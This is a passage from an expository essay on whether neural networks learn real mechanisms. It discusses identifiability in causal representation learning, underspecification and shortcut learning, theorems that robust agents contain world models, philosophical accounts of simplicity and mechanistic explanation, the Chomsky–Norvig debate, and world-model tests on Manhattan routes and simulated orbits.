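u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

u and v are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A network that represents u and v, then converts them back to size and brightness before drawing the picture, generates the same pictures with the same frequencies. Nobody can tell from the pictures that size and brightness are the real factors and that u and v are mixtures. Locatello and colleagues showed that any set of independent factors with a probability density can be scrambled this way. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets and found that the random starting point and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without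 labels.

Later work in causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causal variables from raw data, has shown what extra information is enough. The simplest kind is a known change of conditions. Suppose a second batch of pictures comes from a place with more varied lighting, which raises the variance of b from 1 to 4. Size and brightness are still independent, but u and v now have a covariance of −1.5, which shows that they are mixtures. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020), Khemakhem and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea. If the factors are independent within each batch, and their distributions differ between batches in enough ways, the data determine the factors up to their order and a change of scale for each.

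That result does not cover factors that cause one another. For those, *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires et al., 2023) assumes that all the relations are linear, both among the factors and between the factors and the measurements. One intervention on each factor is then enough, but if any factor has no intervention, different models can fit the same data. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen et al., 2023) drops the assumption of linearity. Its general guarantee requires two different interventions on each factor, each of which cuts the factor off from its usual causes. The researcher does not need to know which factor each intervention acted on.

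A system with a hundred hidden factors could therefore need one or two hundred kinds of experiment. Lange and Kording suggest that in messy everyday settings, researchers should worry less about such guarantees and look for "good enough" models that help people act. That is sensible advice for building a robot, but a claim that a network has found the mechanism depends on whether the guarantee holds.

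### Equally accurate models

In practice researchers have limited data, and many quite different models fit it about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same events. His 32 distinct networks with similar test errors were one example. Another was choosing the best five of 30 candidate variables for a linear regression. There are 142,506 possible sets of five, and Breiman noted that many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Different variables appear to matter depending on which of these equations a researcher picks.

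D'Amour and colleagues examined what this means for deployed systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which they first released in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified, in their sense, if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They begin with an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of cases grows at a rate of

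β − 1/D.

With β = 0.4 and D = 5, the growth rate is 0.2 a day. It is also 0.2 with β = 0.3 and D = 10, so the early case counts fit both settings equally well. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once under the first setting and about 30% under the second.

Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, which differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary held-out photographs the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated photographs the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies had learned to rely on somewhat different features, which the usual test had not revealed. Networks that graded diabetic eye disease varied in the same way on images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

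Sometimes all the copies of a model make the same mistake because a shortcut is the easiest pattern to learn. Zech and colleagues documented a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the others, so an image's source helped predict the diagnosis. A network could identify that source with more than 99.9% accuracy, partly from cues such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

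On held-out images from the same two institutions it was trained on, the pneumonia network had a 0.93 chance of scoring a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked Mount Sinai patients above the rest would have reached 0.86. The network's figure dropped to 0.82 at a third hospital, in Indiana, but that drop could have had other causes, such as different equipment. So Zech and colleagues resampled the training images to change how common pneumonia was at each institution. When they made it ten times more common at one than at the other, the network did better on held-out images from those institutions than when the rates were equal, but it did no better in Indiana. This showed that the network was using the institution to predict pneumonia, because they had changed only how strongly the two were linked.

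### What robust decisions require

Unlike the results so far, the theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows what success can establish. If an agent makes good decisions across a wide enough range of changed conditions, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment.

An agent here is anything that picks a decision on the basis of what it observes, so a classifier counts. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible decision-maker:

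δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy],

where U is the utility, a score for how well things turn out, and a policy is a rule for choosing decisions. The changed conditions are interventions on the variables of the environment, and random mixtures of them. Somebody tells the agent which intervention or mixture is in force, but the agent gets no chance to retrain. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment and who has to make good decisions from the first day.

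The post *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* sketches an intuition for the theorem. An agent that keeps the utility high through all sorts of disturbances must have learned how the utility depends on its direct causes, then how those depend on their own causes, and so on back up the chain. The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that an agent may bet on whether Y will be 1 or 0. It gains 1 if it bets and Y is 1, loses 1 if it bets and Y is 0, and gets nothing if it declines. The experimenter announces that with probability q she will force X to 1, and otherwise she will force Y to 0. Let p be the probability that Y is 1 when someone forces X to 1. The bet is worth

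q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2qp − 1

on average, so a perfect agent starts betting when q passes 1/(2p). If it starts at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. The experimenter repeats the procedure with X forced to 0. If p comes out at 0.6 this time, X affects Y, and she has learned this without ever looking at Y.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. If its regret is at most 0.05, it can choose wrongly only while the bet is worth between −0.05 and 0.05, so if it switches at 0.625, p lies between 0.76 and 0.84. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

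This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because good decisions under interventions already contain second-layer information. Together, the two theorems limit what training can achieve. A network trained only on pairs from the two-variable example has no basis for choosing between 1.6 and 0 when someone sets X to 2. The safest prediction is 0.8, which adds 0.64 to the expected squared error whichever system is real, and no training method could guarantee a smaller increase from the same data.

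The result assumes that the agent does well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including any it cannot observe, and no real test comes close to that. Richens and Everitt expect that success under fewer interventions would reveal part of the causal model, but they don't say which part. The reconstruction covers only variables that affect the utility, and it can fail in finely tuned environments, for instance where a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

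The 2024 theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the environment that determines its score. This holds for a forecaster whose forecasts nobody acts on, but not for an industrial robot that moves about and changes the things it handles. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extending the result to such cases.

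### What competence at long tasks requires

A second theorem concerns agents that pursue varied goals rather than agents that face changed conditions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states, where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent sees the state in full and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences, and a goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Regret is now measured as a proportion, so a failure rate of δ means that, on every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

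The proof infers what an agent expects from the goals it chooses. For example, a robot might have to push a door 100 times, where the door opens on some unknown fraction p of pushes. Before it starts, the robot presses a red button to choose the target of at most k openings, or a blue button to choose more than k. A competent robot picks the likelier target, so the experimenter can estimate p by varying k and watching which button the robot presses, without seeing the door move. If the robot switches from blue to red at around k = 70, then p is about 0.7. The same method works for every transition in the environment.

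Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) counts the depth of such a goal as twice the number of attempts plus one, so 100 pushes give n = 201. For a door with p = 0.7 and a robot with δ = 0.1, the estimate is then within 0.05 of the true value. A robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one would give the same accuracy if it maintained that standard on goals with a depth of about 1,700. The relative error can be much larger for rare events. When p is 0.001, the possible error at n = 201 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.003, three times the probability itself, so the robot may have learned nothing useful about such events.

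An agent whose goals all concern the next step doesn't need to have learned any of these probabilities. It only has to know which action is more likely to work, and it would behave the same way whether the actions' chances of success were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They also tested the method where its assumptions fail, using agents trained in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error of the recovered probabilities still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became competent at goals of greater depth n. This is encouraging, but a laboratory or a cell has far more states, and not all of them are visible.

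The agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which is less than a full causal model. The predictive model includes the effects of the agent's own actions, but not necessarily the causal relations between variables within a single state. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X causes Y. The transition probabilities are almost always compatible with either X causing Y or Y causing X, and an agent can plan well without knowing which is right. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

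Both theorems also use "contain" in a weak sense, meaning only that an outsider can compute the model from the agent's choices. Neither shows that the agent consults a model when it chooses, and Richens and colleagues say they make no claim about this. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the 2025 theorem, although nothing in it would correspond to the door. A real network could never hold such a table and has to compress its behaviour somehow, but that argument is separate from the theorem.

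Several extensions have relaxed the other assumptions. Cifuentes shows that an agent that chooses partly at random must also have learned its environment if its failure rate is below one half, though the estimate is less accurate. He also needs a narrower set of goals than the original theorem, and extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also study such environments, assuming that the experimenter can restart the environment and probe the agent repeatedly. They recover a model of how the agent's observations change, which may contain little information about the hidden states behind them.

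Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets the original condition. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the agent fails more often than that. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible at one step, and has to repeat that step 500 times, succeeds less than 1% as often as the best agent.

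They therefore test one transition at a time. An agent that books flights online may have an accurate model of logging in and paying but a hopeless one of pages it never needs. For a transition that passes their test with failure rate δ, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

With n = 100, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.7, that is about 0.03. But the algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices agree with it. It can therefore certify that an agent has learned part of a mechanism that somebody already knows, but a scientist who hopes to learn an unknown mechanism from the agent can't use it, because they don't know the true probability.

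## Must an explanation be simpler than what it explains?

When several mechanisms fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, perhaps for one or more of three reasons. Simplicity may be evidence that a theory is true, or at least that it will predict well. It may be part of what an explanation is, so that even an accurate model would explain nothing if it were as complicated as the system it copies. Or explanations may have to be simple only so that people can understand them. In that last case, a network with a billion parameters could contain a good explanation that nobody can follow, but it probably could not if simplicity is part of what an explanation is.

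### Simplicity as evidence

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended simplicity as a guide to prediction in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). They relied on the theorem behind the Akaike criterion, which estimates how well a family of models, such as all straight lines, will predict new data from the same source. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the estimate is

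log-likelihood of the best-fitting member − k,

where the log-likelihood measures fit (higher is better) and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose the best straight line has a log-likelihood of −52 with three parameters, and the best cubic curve has −51 with five. The scores are −55 and −56, so the line should predict better although it fits slightly worse. This is the trade-off between bias and variance again, so if the true relation is curved, the cubic will win once there are enough data.

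Forster and Sober applied the idea to astronomy. Ptolemy had a separate model for each of the five known planets, and each model included a circle that actually reflected the Earth's motion. Copernicus replaced the five circles with one, the Earth's orbit. If two such systems fit the observations equally well, the theorem favours the one with fewer adjustable numbers.

That is a reason to trust a simple theory's forecasts, but not to think the theory is true. As Forster and Sober point out, every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the hypothesis that the truth is some straight line can't be more probable than the hypothesis that it is some parabola. The criterion also can't distinguish the system in which X causes Y from the one in which Y causes X. They have the same number of parameters and fit the data equally well, so they get the same score.

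### Unification

Michael Friedman made simplicity part of explanation in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974). He argued that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of phenomena we have to accept as brute facts. For example, physicists once had separate laws for how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume and for how fast a gas leaks through a small hole. The kinetic theory let them derive both laws from the motion of molecules.

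Brute facts are hard to count, since "and" can join any two laws into one. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Philip Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead. One pattern is to work out the forces on a body, put them into Newton's second law and solve for the motion. On his account, the best explanations belong to the system that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns.

Newton's comparison of the Moon with falling objects shows what unification can achieve. Near the ground, things fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so an inverse-square force should give it an acceleration of 9.8/60², or 0.0027. An astronomer can also calculate the acceleration from the Moon's orbit, as

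4π²r/T²,

where r is the distance, 384,000 kilometres, and T is the period, 27.3 days. The answer is again 0.0027. Measurements of falling stones had become evidence about the Moon. Freeborn takes from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis the idea that a hypothesis is unified when evidence for one part supports the others. Votsis calls a hypothesis "monstrous" if it merely strings together claims that give each other no such support.

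Kitcher thought that unification could also account for why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the other way round. He argued that we already need a pattern of argument that derives the sizes of objects from how they were made or how they grew, because it also covers objects that cast no shadow. Deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern without adding conclusions. Eric Barnes objected in 1992 that Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time. An astronomer can derive today's planetary positions from next year's without adding a pattern, but next year's positions do not explain today's. Unification alone therefore does not distinguish causes from effects.

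Posner and colleagues combine unification with mechanisms by treating explanation as a search for the smallest set of reusable mechanisms that accounts for the most observations. They also cite Herbert Simon's argument that many complex systems can be described briefly because they consist of a few kinds of subsystem, repeated many times and only weakly connected. If Simon is right, whether a simple explanation exists depends on how the system is built.

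### Counting the bits

Freeborn makes economy precise with the principle of minimum description length, which adds two quantities:

L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H).

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, and L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the hypothesis. A hypothesis compresses the data only if their sum is less than the length of the data alone.

Suppose an astronomer has recorded 1,000 positions for each of eight planets, all moving in one plane. Each position has two coordinates, and each coordinate takes 20 bits.

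| Method | Numbers to store | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Table of positions | 8 × 1,000 × 2 = 16,000 | 320,000 |
| A separate ellipse for each planet | 8 × 5 = 40 | 800 |
| One force law | 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 | 660 |

The five numbers for an ellipse give its size, elongation and orientation, and the planet's period and starting point. The force law requires only four numbers per planet, two for its starting position and two for its starting velocity, plus one constant, shared by all eight planets, for the strength of the Sun's pull.

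The ellipses and the force law also need rules for turning these numbers into positions. Written as a computer program, each set of rules might take a few thousand bits, which is tiny compared with the table. But Newton's numbers take only 140 fewer bits than those for separate ellipses, about the length of 18 characters of code. If his program is longer by more than that, the saving disappears. Kepler's third law would give the same saving, because it gives each planet's period from the size of its orbit and one shared constant, which also reduces the 40 numbers to 33.

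The main advantage of Newton's law is that it covers much more than ellipses. The planets also pull on one another. Suppose that, because of these pulls, the ellipses give the last three bits of each of the 16,000 coordinates wrong. Correcting them would take 48,000 bits, whereas Newton's law would need only the eight planets' masses, or 160 bits. The same law applies to comets, tides and cannonballs, each of which would otherwise require its own rule.

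A short description may still miss the mechanism. Freeborn notes that a network that relies on a shortcut also compresses its training data. For example, the hospital markers on X-rays would help a network compress its data well.

### Leaving out what makes no difference

Michael Strevens gives a different reason for abstraction in *Depth* (2008). He proposes starting with a full causal account of an event, then removing or blurring as much detail as possible while the rest still guarantees that the event happens. If a cricket ball breaks a window, we can leave out the ball's colour and replace its exact speed with "fast enough to break the glass". Whatever is left made a difference to the outcome. Strevens does not allow blurring that produces a mere list of alternatives, such as "a fast ball or a nearby explosion", because these would break the glass by different processes. A simulation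 of every atom in the ball and the window would include the explanation, along with many details that don't belong in it.

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that a model can explain a system it barely resembles. One of their examples is the lattice gas, in which imaginary particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to simple rules. On a large scale, these particles flow through a pipe much as water does, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Real molecules do not move on a grid, but according to Batterman and Rice, the explanation comes from showing that such details make no difference to the large-scale flow.

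The spread of ink in still water is an easier case. Water molecules knock each ink particle back and forth, and two models can describe this movement along a line. In one, each knock moves the particle one unit to the left or right with equal probability. In the other, each knock moves it by any distance between −√3 and √3 units, all equally likely. The movement per knock has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both models, so after 10,000 independent knocks the particle's typical distance from the start is √10,000, or 100 units.

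The shapes of the two distributions also converge. Adding the knocks in pairs and dividing each sum by √2 keeps the variance at 1 but halves the excess kurtosis, a standard measure of shape that is 0 for a bell curve. The excess kurtosis starts at −2 in the first model and −1.2 in the second. After ten pairings, which combine 1,024 knocks, it is about −0.002 and −0.001. Almost nothing of the original rule remains except the variance. Physicists call this repeated grouping and rescaling renormalisation.

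Marc Lange replied in 2015 that minimal models share features with their targets, and that these shared features provide the explanation. In the ink example, the real knocks, like those in the model, must be roughly independent and have a finite variance. Batterman and Rice accept that there are common features but say that someone still has to show why those features are enough. Either way, forecasts of how ink spreads provide almost no information about single knocks. A network could learn the correct law of spreading and still represent the molecules wrongly or not at all.

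### Idealisation

Scientists also put things into their models that they know to be false. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that they do this everywhere and seldom try to remove the falsehoods later. Biologists, for instance, often assume that a population is infinite. This eliminates random changes in how common a gene is and isolates the effect of natural selection. In a real population of N animals, a gene with frequency p changes by chance in one generation with a standard deviation of

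√(p(1 − p)/2N).

For p = 0.5, this is 0.05 in a population of 50 but only 0.005 in a population of 5,000. The assumption may be harmless in a large population but seriously misleading in a small one.

Potochnik thinks science aims at human understanding, and that people, whose minds are limited, understand a complicated world by picking out one causal pattern at a time. Which pattern they need depends on what they want to know. On this view, good explanations are simple largely because of the people who use them. A network too complicated to follow would then be a poor explanation for us, but its complexity would not be evidence that it has not learned the mechanism.

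### Mapping a model onto real parts

Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanations care more about whether a model corresponds to the system than about whether it is simple. David Kaplan and Carl Craver set out a mapping requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts.

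They used it against a simple and successful model of finger movements. People can wag their two index fingers in step or alternately, but if they start alternately and speed up, the fingers suddenly fall into step. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model describes this with

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where φ is the phase difference between the fingers, 0 in step and π when they alternate. A small deviation from alternation grows at a rate of a − 4b, so it dies away only while b/a is more than 1/4. The ratio falls as the fingers speed up, and once it drops below 1/4, alternation becomes unstable. Deviations from moving in step change at a rate of −a − 4b and always die away. The model also correctly predicted that the fingers would wobble more just before the switch. Kaplan and Craver nonetheless classed it as a description, because φ, a and b do not stand for any parts of the nervous system.

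Craver also holds, as Wesley Salmon did, that explanations are facts in the world. On this view, the explanation of a nerve impulse is the mechanism in the nerve, whether or not anyone has described it, and it may be too complicated for anyone to grasp. William Bechtel and others object that explaining is something people do, and that a mechanism explains nothing until somebody represents it. This is partly a dispute about the word "explanation", and whichever side is right, whether a network contains the mechanism depends on the mapping.

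### How much detail does a mechanism need?

Arnon Levy and Bechtel showed that the mapping requirement leaves room for abstraction in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013). They discuss small gene circuits that biologists find again and again in cells. In one, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z comes on only when both X and enough of Y's product are present. After X comes on, the product of Y rises towards its full level as

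1 − e^(−αt),

where α is the rate at which the cell breaks down or dilutes the product. If Z needs half the full level, it comes on after ln 2/α. With α = 0.035 per minute the delay is about 20 minutes, so the circuit ignores shorter signals. Any three genes connected in this way would do the same, and so would suitable electronic parts. The explanation says nothing about what the parts are made of but keeps their activities and organisation.

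In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and Kaplan argued that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the question. They were answering some critics who had taken the mechanists to mean that more detail is always better. A biologist needs the value of α to explain why Z responds after 20 minutes rather than 40, but needs only the wiring and the slow build-up of Y's product to explain why Z ignores brief signals. This view is close to Strevens's, but Craver and Kaplan still disagree with Batterman and Rice, who deny that explanation always depends on a mapping.

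It is hard to say what would count as a mapping between a neural network and a brain. A unit in an artificial network doesn't have to correspond to a particular neuron in a monkey's brain, just as a neuron in one monkey doesn't have to correspond to a particular neuron in another. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2021) propose matching a model to a brain the way neuroscientists match one animal's brain to another's. For example, if recordings from one monkey predict 70% of the variation in another's, then a network that also predicts 70% matches as well as a second monkey does. They also require the model to be runnable, meaning that it can take an input and produce the behaviour in question.

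Under this standard, having many parameters does not count against a network. A network with millions of parameters is still highly abstract if it leaves out the chemistry of the cells. But with flexible enough transformations, researchers could match two quite different mechanisms, so the result depends on how strictly they limit those transformations.

### Chomsky and Norvig

The dispute over statistical models of language involved both simplicity and mechanism. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky complained that researchers had begun to count approximating unanalysed data as scientific success. He explained the point to Katz (2012), in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, by imagining that somebody closed the physics department and fed endless videotapes of the view from a window into the biggest available computer. Chomsky accepted that this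 would forecast events outside the window much better than physicists can, but said it would not give the understanding that physicists get from studying idealised cases, such as frictionless planes, and adding complications later. He argued that a good approximation to the archives of the *Wall Street Journal* would likewise teach us nothing about English.

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, which divides Chomsky's complaint into five points. One is that statistical models are incomprehensible and therefore give no insight. Another is that they produce sentences in the wrong way, since people don't choose each word from a table of probabilities based on the words before it. These are different faults, because a model can be easy to understand but wrong about the mechanism, or right about the mechanism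 but hard to understand.

Norvig agreed that nobody can make sense of billions of parameters one by one, but argued that researchers can learn from where a model fails and how it improves with data. He also agreed that the simplest word-by-word models cannot handle all of English. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the ending of "fiddles" depends on "she". A model that looks back only n words misses the connection if the speaker repeats "ever" more than n times. Norvig replied that other probabilistic models do not have this limit. Even a crude one assigned Chomsky's grammatical sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a probability about 10,000 times higher than the same words in reverse order. Norvig had trained it on books published from 1800 to 1954, before Chomsky's sentence appeared in print.

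Norvig's own examples show what a simple theory can cost and what it can offer. The spelling rule "I before E" is right about 79% of the time in a trillion words of text. Adding "except after C" reduces this to 75%, because words such as "science" and "species" are so common. He also considers the nine justices of the US Supreme Court, who all shake hands with one another. The number of handshakes among n justices is

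n(n − 1)/2,

but a table with the values for 0 to 9 describes the same function. Norvig concludes that we could prefer the formula only for reasons outside the theory itself, such as its usefulness if Congress added a tenth justice.

The formula differs from the table in more than length, because it comes from an account of what produces the total, namely that each pair shakes hands once. Someone who knows this can work out that if the newest justice refused to shake hands, the total for nine justices would fall from 36 to 28. Neither the table nor the bare formula gives that answer, so the ability to work it out doesn't come from the formula's brevity.

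Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* separates Chomsky's view that science aims at explanation from his preference for highly artificial experiments. Karl von Frisch, who worked out how honeybees communicate by dancing, wanted explanations but did much of his work by watching bees outdoors. He began studying bees because a scientist who studied them in a laboratory had wrongly concluded they were colour-blind.

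Chomsky is right that a close approximation to what people write need not show how they produce it. But he also expects the underlying principles to be few and simple, and this hypothesis about language may be false. Norvig thinks that an adult speaker knows billions of facts about usage, for example that English speakers call an important football match "the big game" and not "the large game". If so, a complete account of the mechanism would be enormous. Large neural networks have since replaced the models the two men argued about. They write fluent English, but that is success in approximating data, which Chomsky had said was not enough.

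### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn argues that deep networks often capture real regularities but seldom organise them into a few general principles, and he calls this the fractured understanding hypothesis. As an example, he cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models do arithmetic with a mixture of rules of thumb rather than with memorised sums or the general method.

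Freeborn gives three reasons to expect such patchworks. A flexible network can represent them easily. Training improves a network by small steps, so it tends to reach a set of local solutions before a general one. Once those solutions have made the error small, further training does little to replace them. A penalty on large parameters or an architecture with a built-in symmetry can make replacement more likely, so he treats fragmentation as a tendency rather than a law.

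Freeborn reports Prasetya's (2022) argument that neural networks are hard to explain on Kitcher's account because each needs its own enormous derivation. Erasmus and Brunet (2022) replied that an explanation can unify less than Newton's theory does and still be an explanation.

A network may have learned a mechanism even if it does not represent it in a single, unified form. Three programs could forecast the orbits of the eight planets equally well. The first applies one copy of Newton's law of gravitation to all the planets. The second has a separate copy for each planet, and all eight use the same stored value for the Sun's mass. The third has eight fitted curves and no masses. If someone doubles the Sun's mass, the first two programs can calculate the new orbits, but the third has no value to change because it does not contain the mechanism. Keeping eight copies of the law is wasteful,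 since any correction has to be made eight times, but each copy represents the gravitational pull correctly.

Suppose that each of the eight copies also stores its own value for the Sun's mass. The forecasts stay the same as long as the eight values agree. But changing the value for Mars doesn't change the predicted orbit of Venus, as if each planet had its own sun. This duplication misrepresents the mechanism, because all the planets share one Sun. Ptolemy's astronomy had the same fault, since it used five separate circles to account for the effects of a single motion, the Earth's yearly orbit.

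A model gets the mechanism wrong when it duplicates a part that exists only once in the system, whereas repeating a rule is only poor organisation. Researchers could look for duplicated parts by changing a shared cause and checking whether every forecast that depends on it changes accordingly. A network might also fail because its fragments approximate the law only within the range of the training data. Tests with masses and distances outside that range would help to reveal this.

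Some mechanisms consist of several distinct processes. The human body warms itself by shivering, cools itself by sweating and adjusts its heat loss by changing blood flow to the skin. These processes use different parts of the body and can fail separately. A network with a separate component for each process would match the mechanism better than a single formula that predicted body temperature equally well.

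## What do networks learn from worlds whose rules are known?

Researchers write the rules of a simulated world, so they can compare what a network has learned with the mechanism that produced its data. They can also generate as much data as they like, so they can rule out too little data as the cause of a failure. Networks trained on such worlds often forecast almost perfectly. Researchers disagree about what else these networks have learned, partly because they test for it in different ways.

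### Directions through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, used the streets of Manhattan as a world with known rules. Each training example was a route between two intersections, written as a list of turns. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learned to predict the next turn. Nearly every turn it predicted was legal at that point in the route.

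The team then worked out the street map that the network's routes would require. The map contained streets that do not exist, some at impossible angles and some passing over other streets. The network also often allowed a continuation after one route to a corner but ruled it out after another, even though drivers have the same options from a corner however they reached it.

The problem appeared when the experimenters occasionally replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one and let it carry on from the new position. Doing this for only 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two-thirds. A driver with a correct map would replan. Networks trained on random routes handled these detours better than those trained on the shortest ones, presumably because the shortest routes rarely include recovering from a wrong turn.

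### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general test of how a network learns something new from a few examples. A network that has learned the states of a world, such as the positions on a map, should have an inductive bias towards patterns that depend only on those states.

They call the test an inductive bias probe. An ordinary probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity, whereas this test uses only the network's answers. Suppose that a network has been trained on the journeys of a lift in a building with three floors. Each journey starts on the first floor and is a list of moves, such as "up, up, down". The state is the floor where the journey ends. The test then goes as follows:

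1. Give each floor a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Take a copy of the trained network and show it a few journeys, each with the label of its final floor. Fine-tune the copy, which means training it further, to predict these labels.
3. Ask the copy to label other journeys.
4. Start again with a fresh copy and new random labels, and repeat this many times.
5. Compare the answers that different journeys received across all the copies.

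Four copies might give these answers:

| Copy | "up" | "up, up, down" | "up, up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Up" and "up, up, down" both end on the second floor, so each copy should give both the same answer. Three of the four do. "Up" and "up, up" end on different floors, and two of the four copies give them the same answer. This is about what we would expect, because two floors receive the same random label half the time.

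The test therefore yields two scores. The same-state score measures how consistently a network gives the same answer to inputs that lead to the same state. The different-state score measures how well it separates inputs that lead to different states. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. Both scores are needed, because a network that gave every input the same answer would have a perfect same-state score. A network that looked only at the last move would do badly on both. It would always treat "up" and "up, up" alike, though they lead to different states, and it could give different answers for "up" and "up, up, down", though they lead to the same state.

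### Positions on a line

Vafa and colleagues tried the test on a world almost as simple as the lift. A walker on a line of two to five positions moves left, moves right or stays put, and cannot step off either end. The researchers trained five types of network on long random walks to predict the next move. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always legal.

That result means little, because staying put is always legal and a network that predicted nothing else would also score 100%. The inductive bias probe was harder to pass, and scores on it fell from high levels as the number of positions on the line grew. With five positions, an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 for same states and 0.92 for different ones. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. Training on walks had raised its same-state score from 0.27, but its different-state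 score had fallen slightly from 0.74.

The networks tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves. On a line of five, the walker can make any of the three moves from the second, third or fourth position. The transformer's different-state score was 0.63 for pairs of positions with the same legal moves and 0.71 for other pairs, and all five types of network showed such a gap. Training encourages this grouping, since the next move depends only on whether the walker is at an end. But a network has to keep count of the steps to detect when the walker has reached an end. A network that forecasts the walks well must therefore track the position in some form, even if it makes little use of that information when it learns a new task.

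Results from the board game Othello suggest that the inductive bias probe can miss useful knowledge. Training a transformer on game records improved its accuracy on a new task from 75% to 96%. The task was to identify which player had more pieces on the board. Yet the trained transformer's same-state score on the probe was no better than an untrained transformer's, and its different-state score was worse.

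### Ten million solar systems

The main experiment in the 2025 paper was on planetary orbits, and its networks are among those Posner and colleagues had in mind. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 positions in a plane, recorded either weekly or every six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, so that the network received positions as tokens from a fixed list, the way a language model receives words. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

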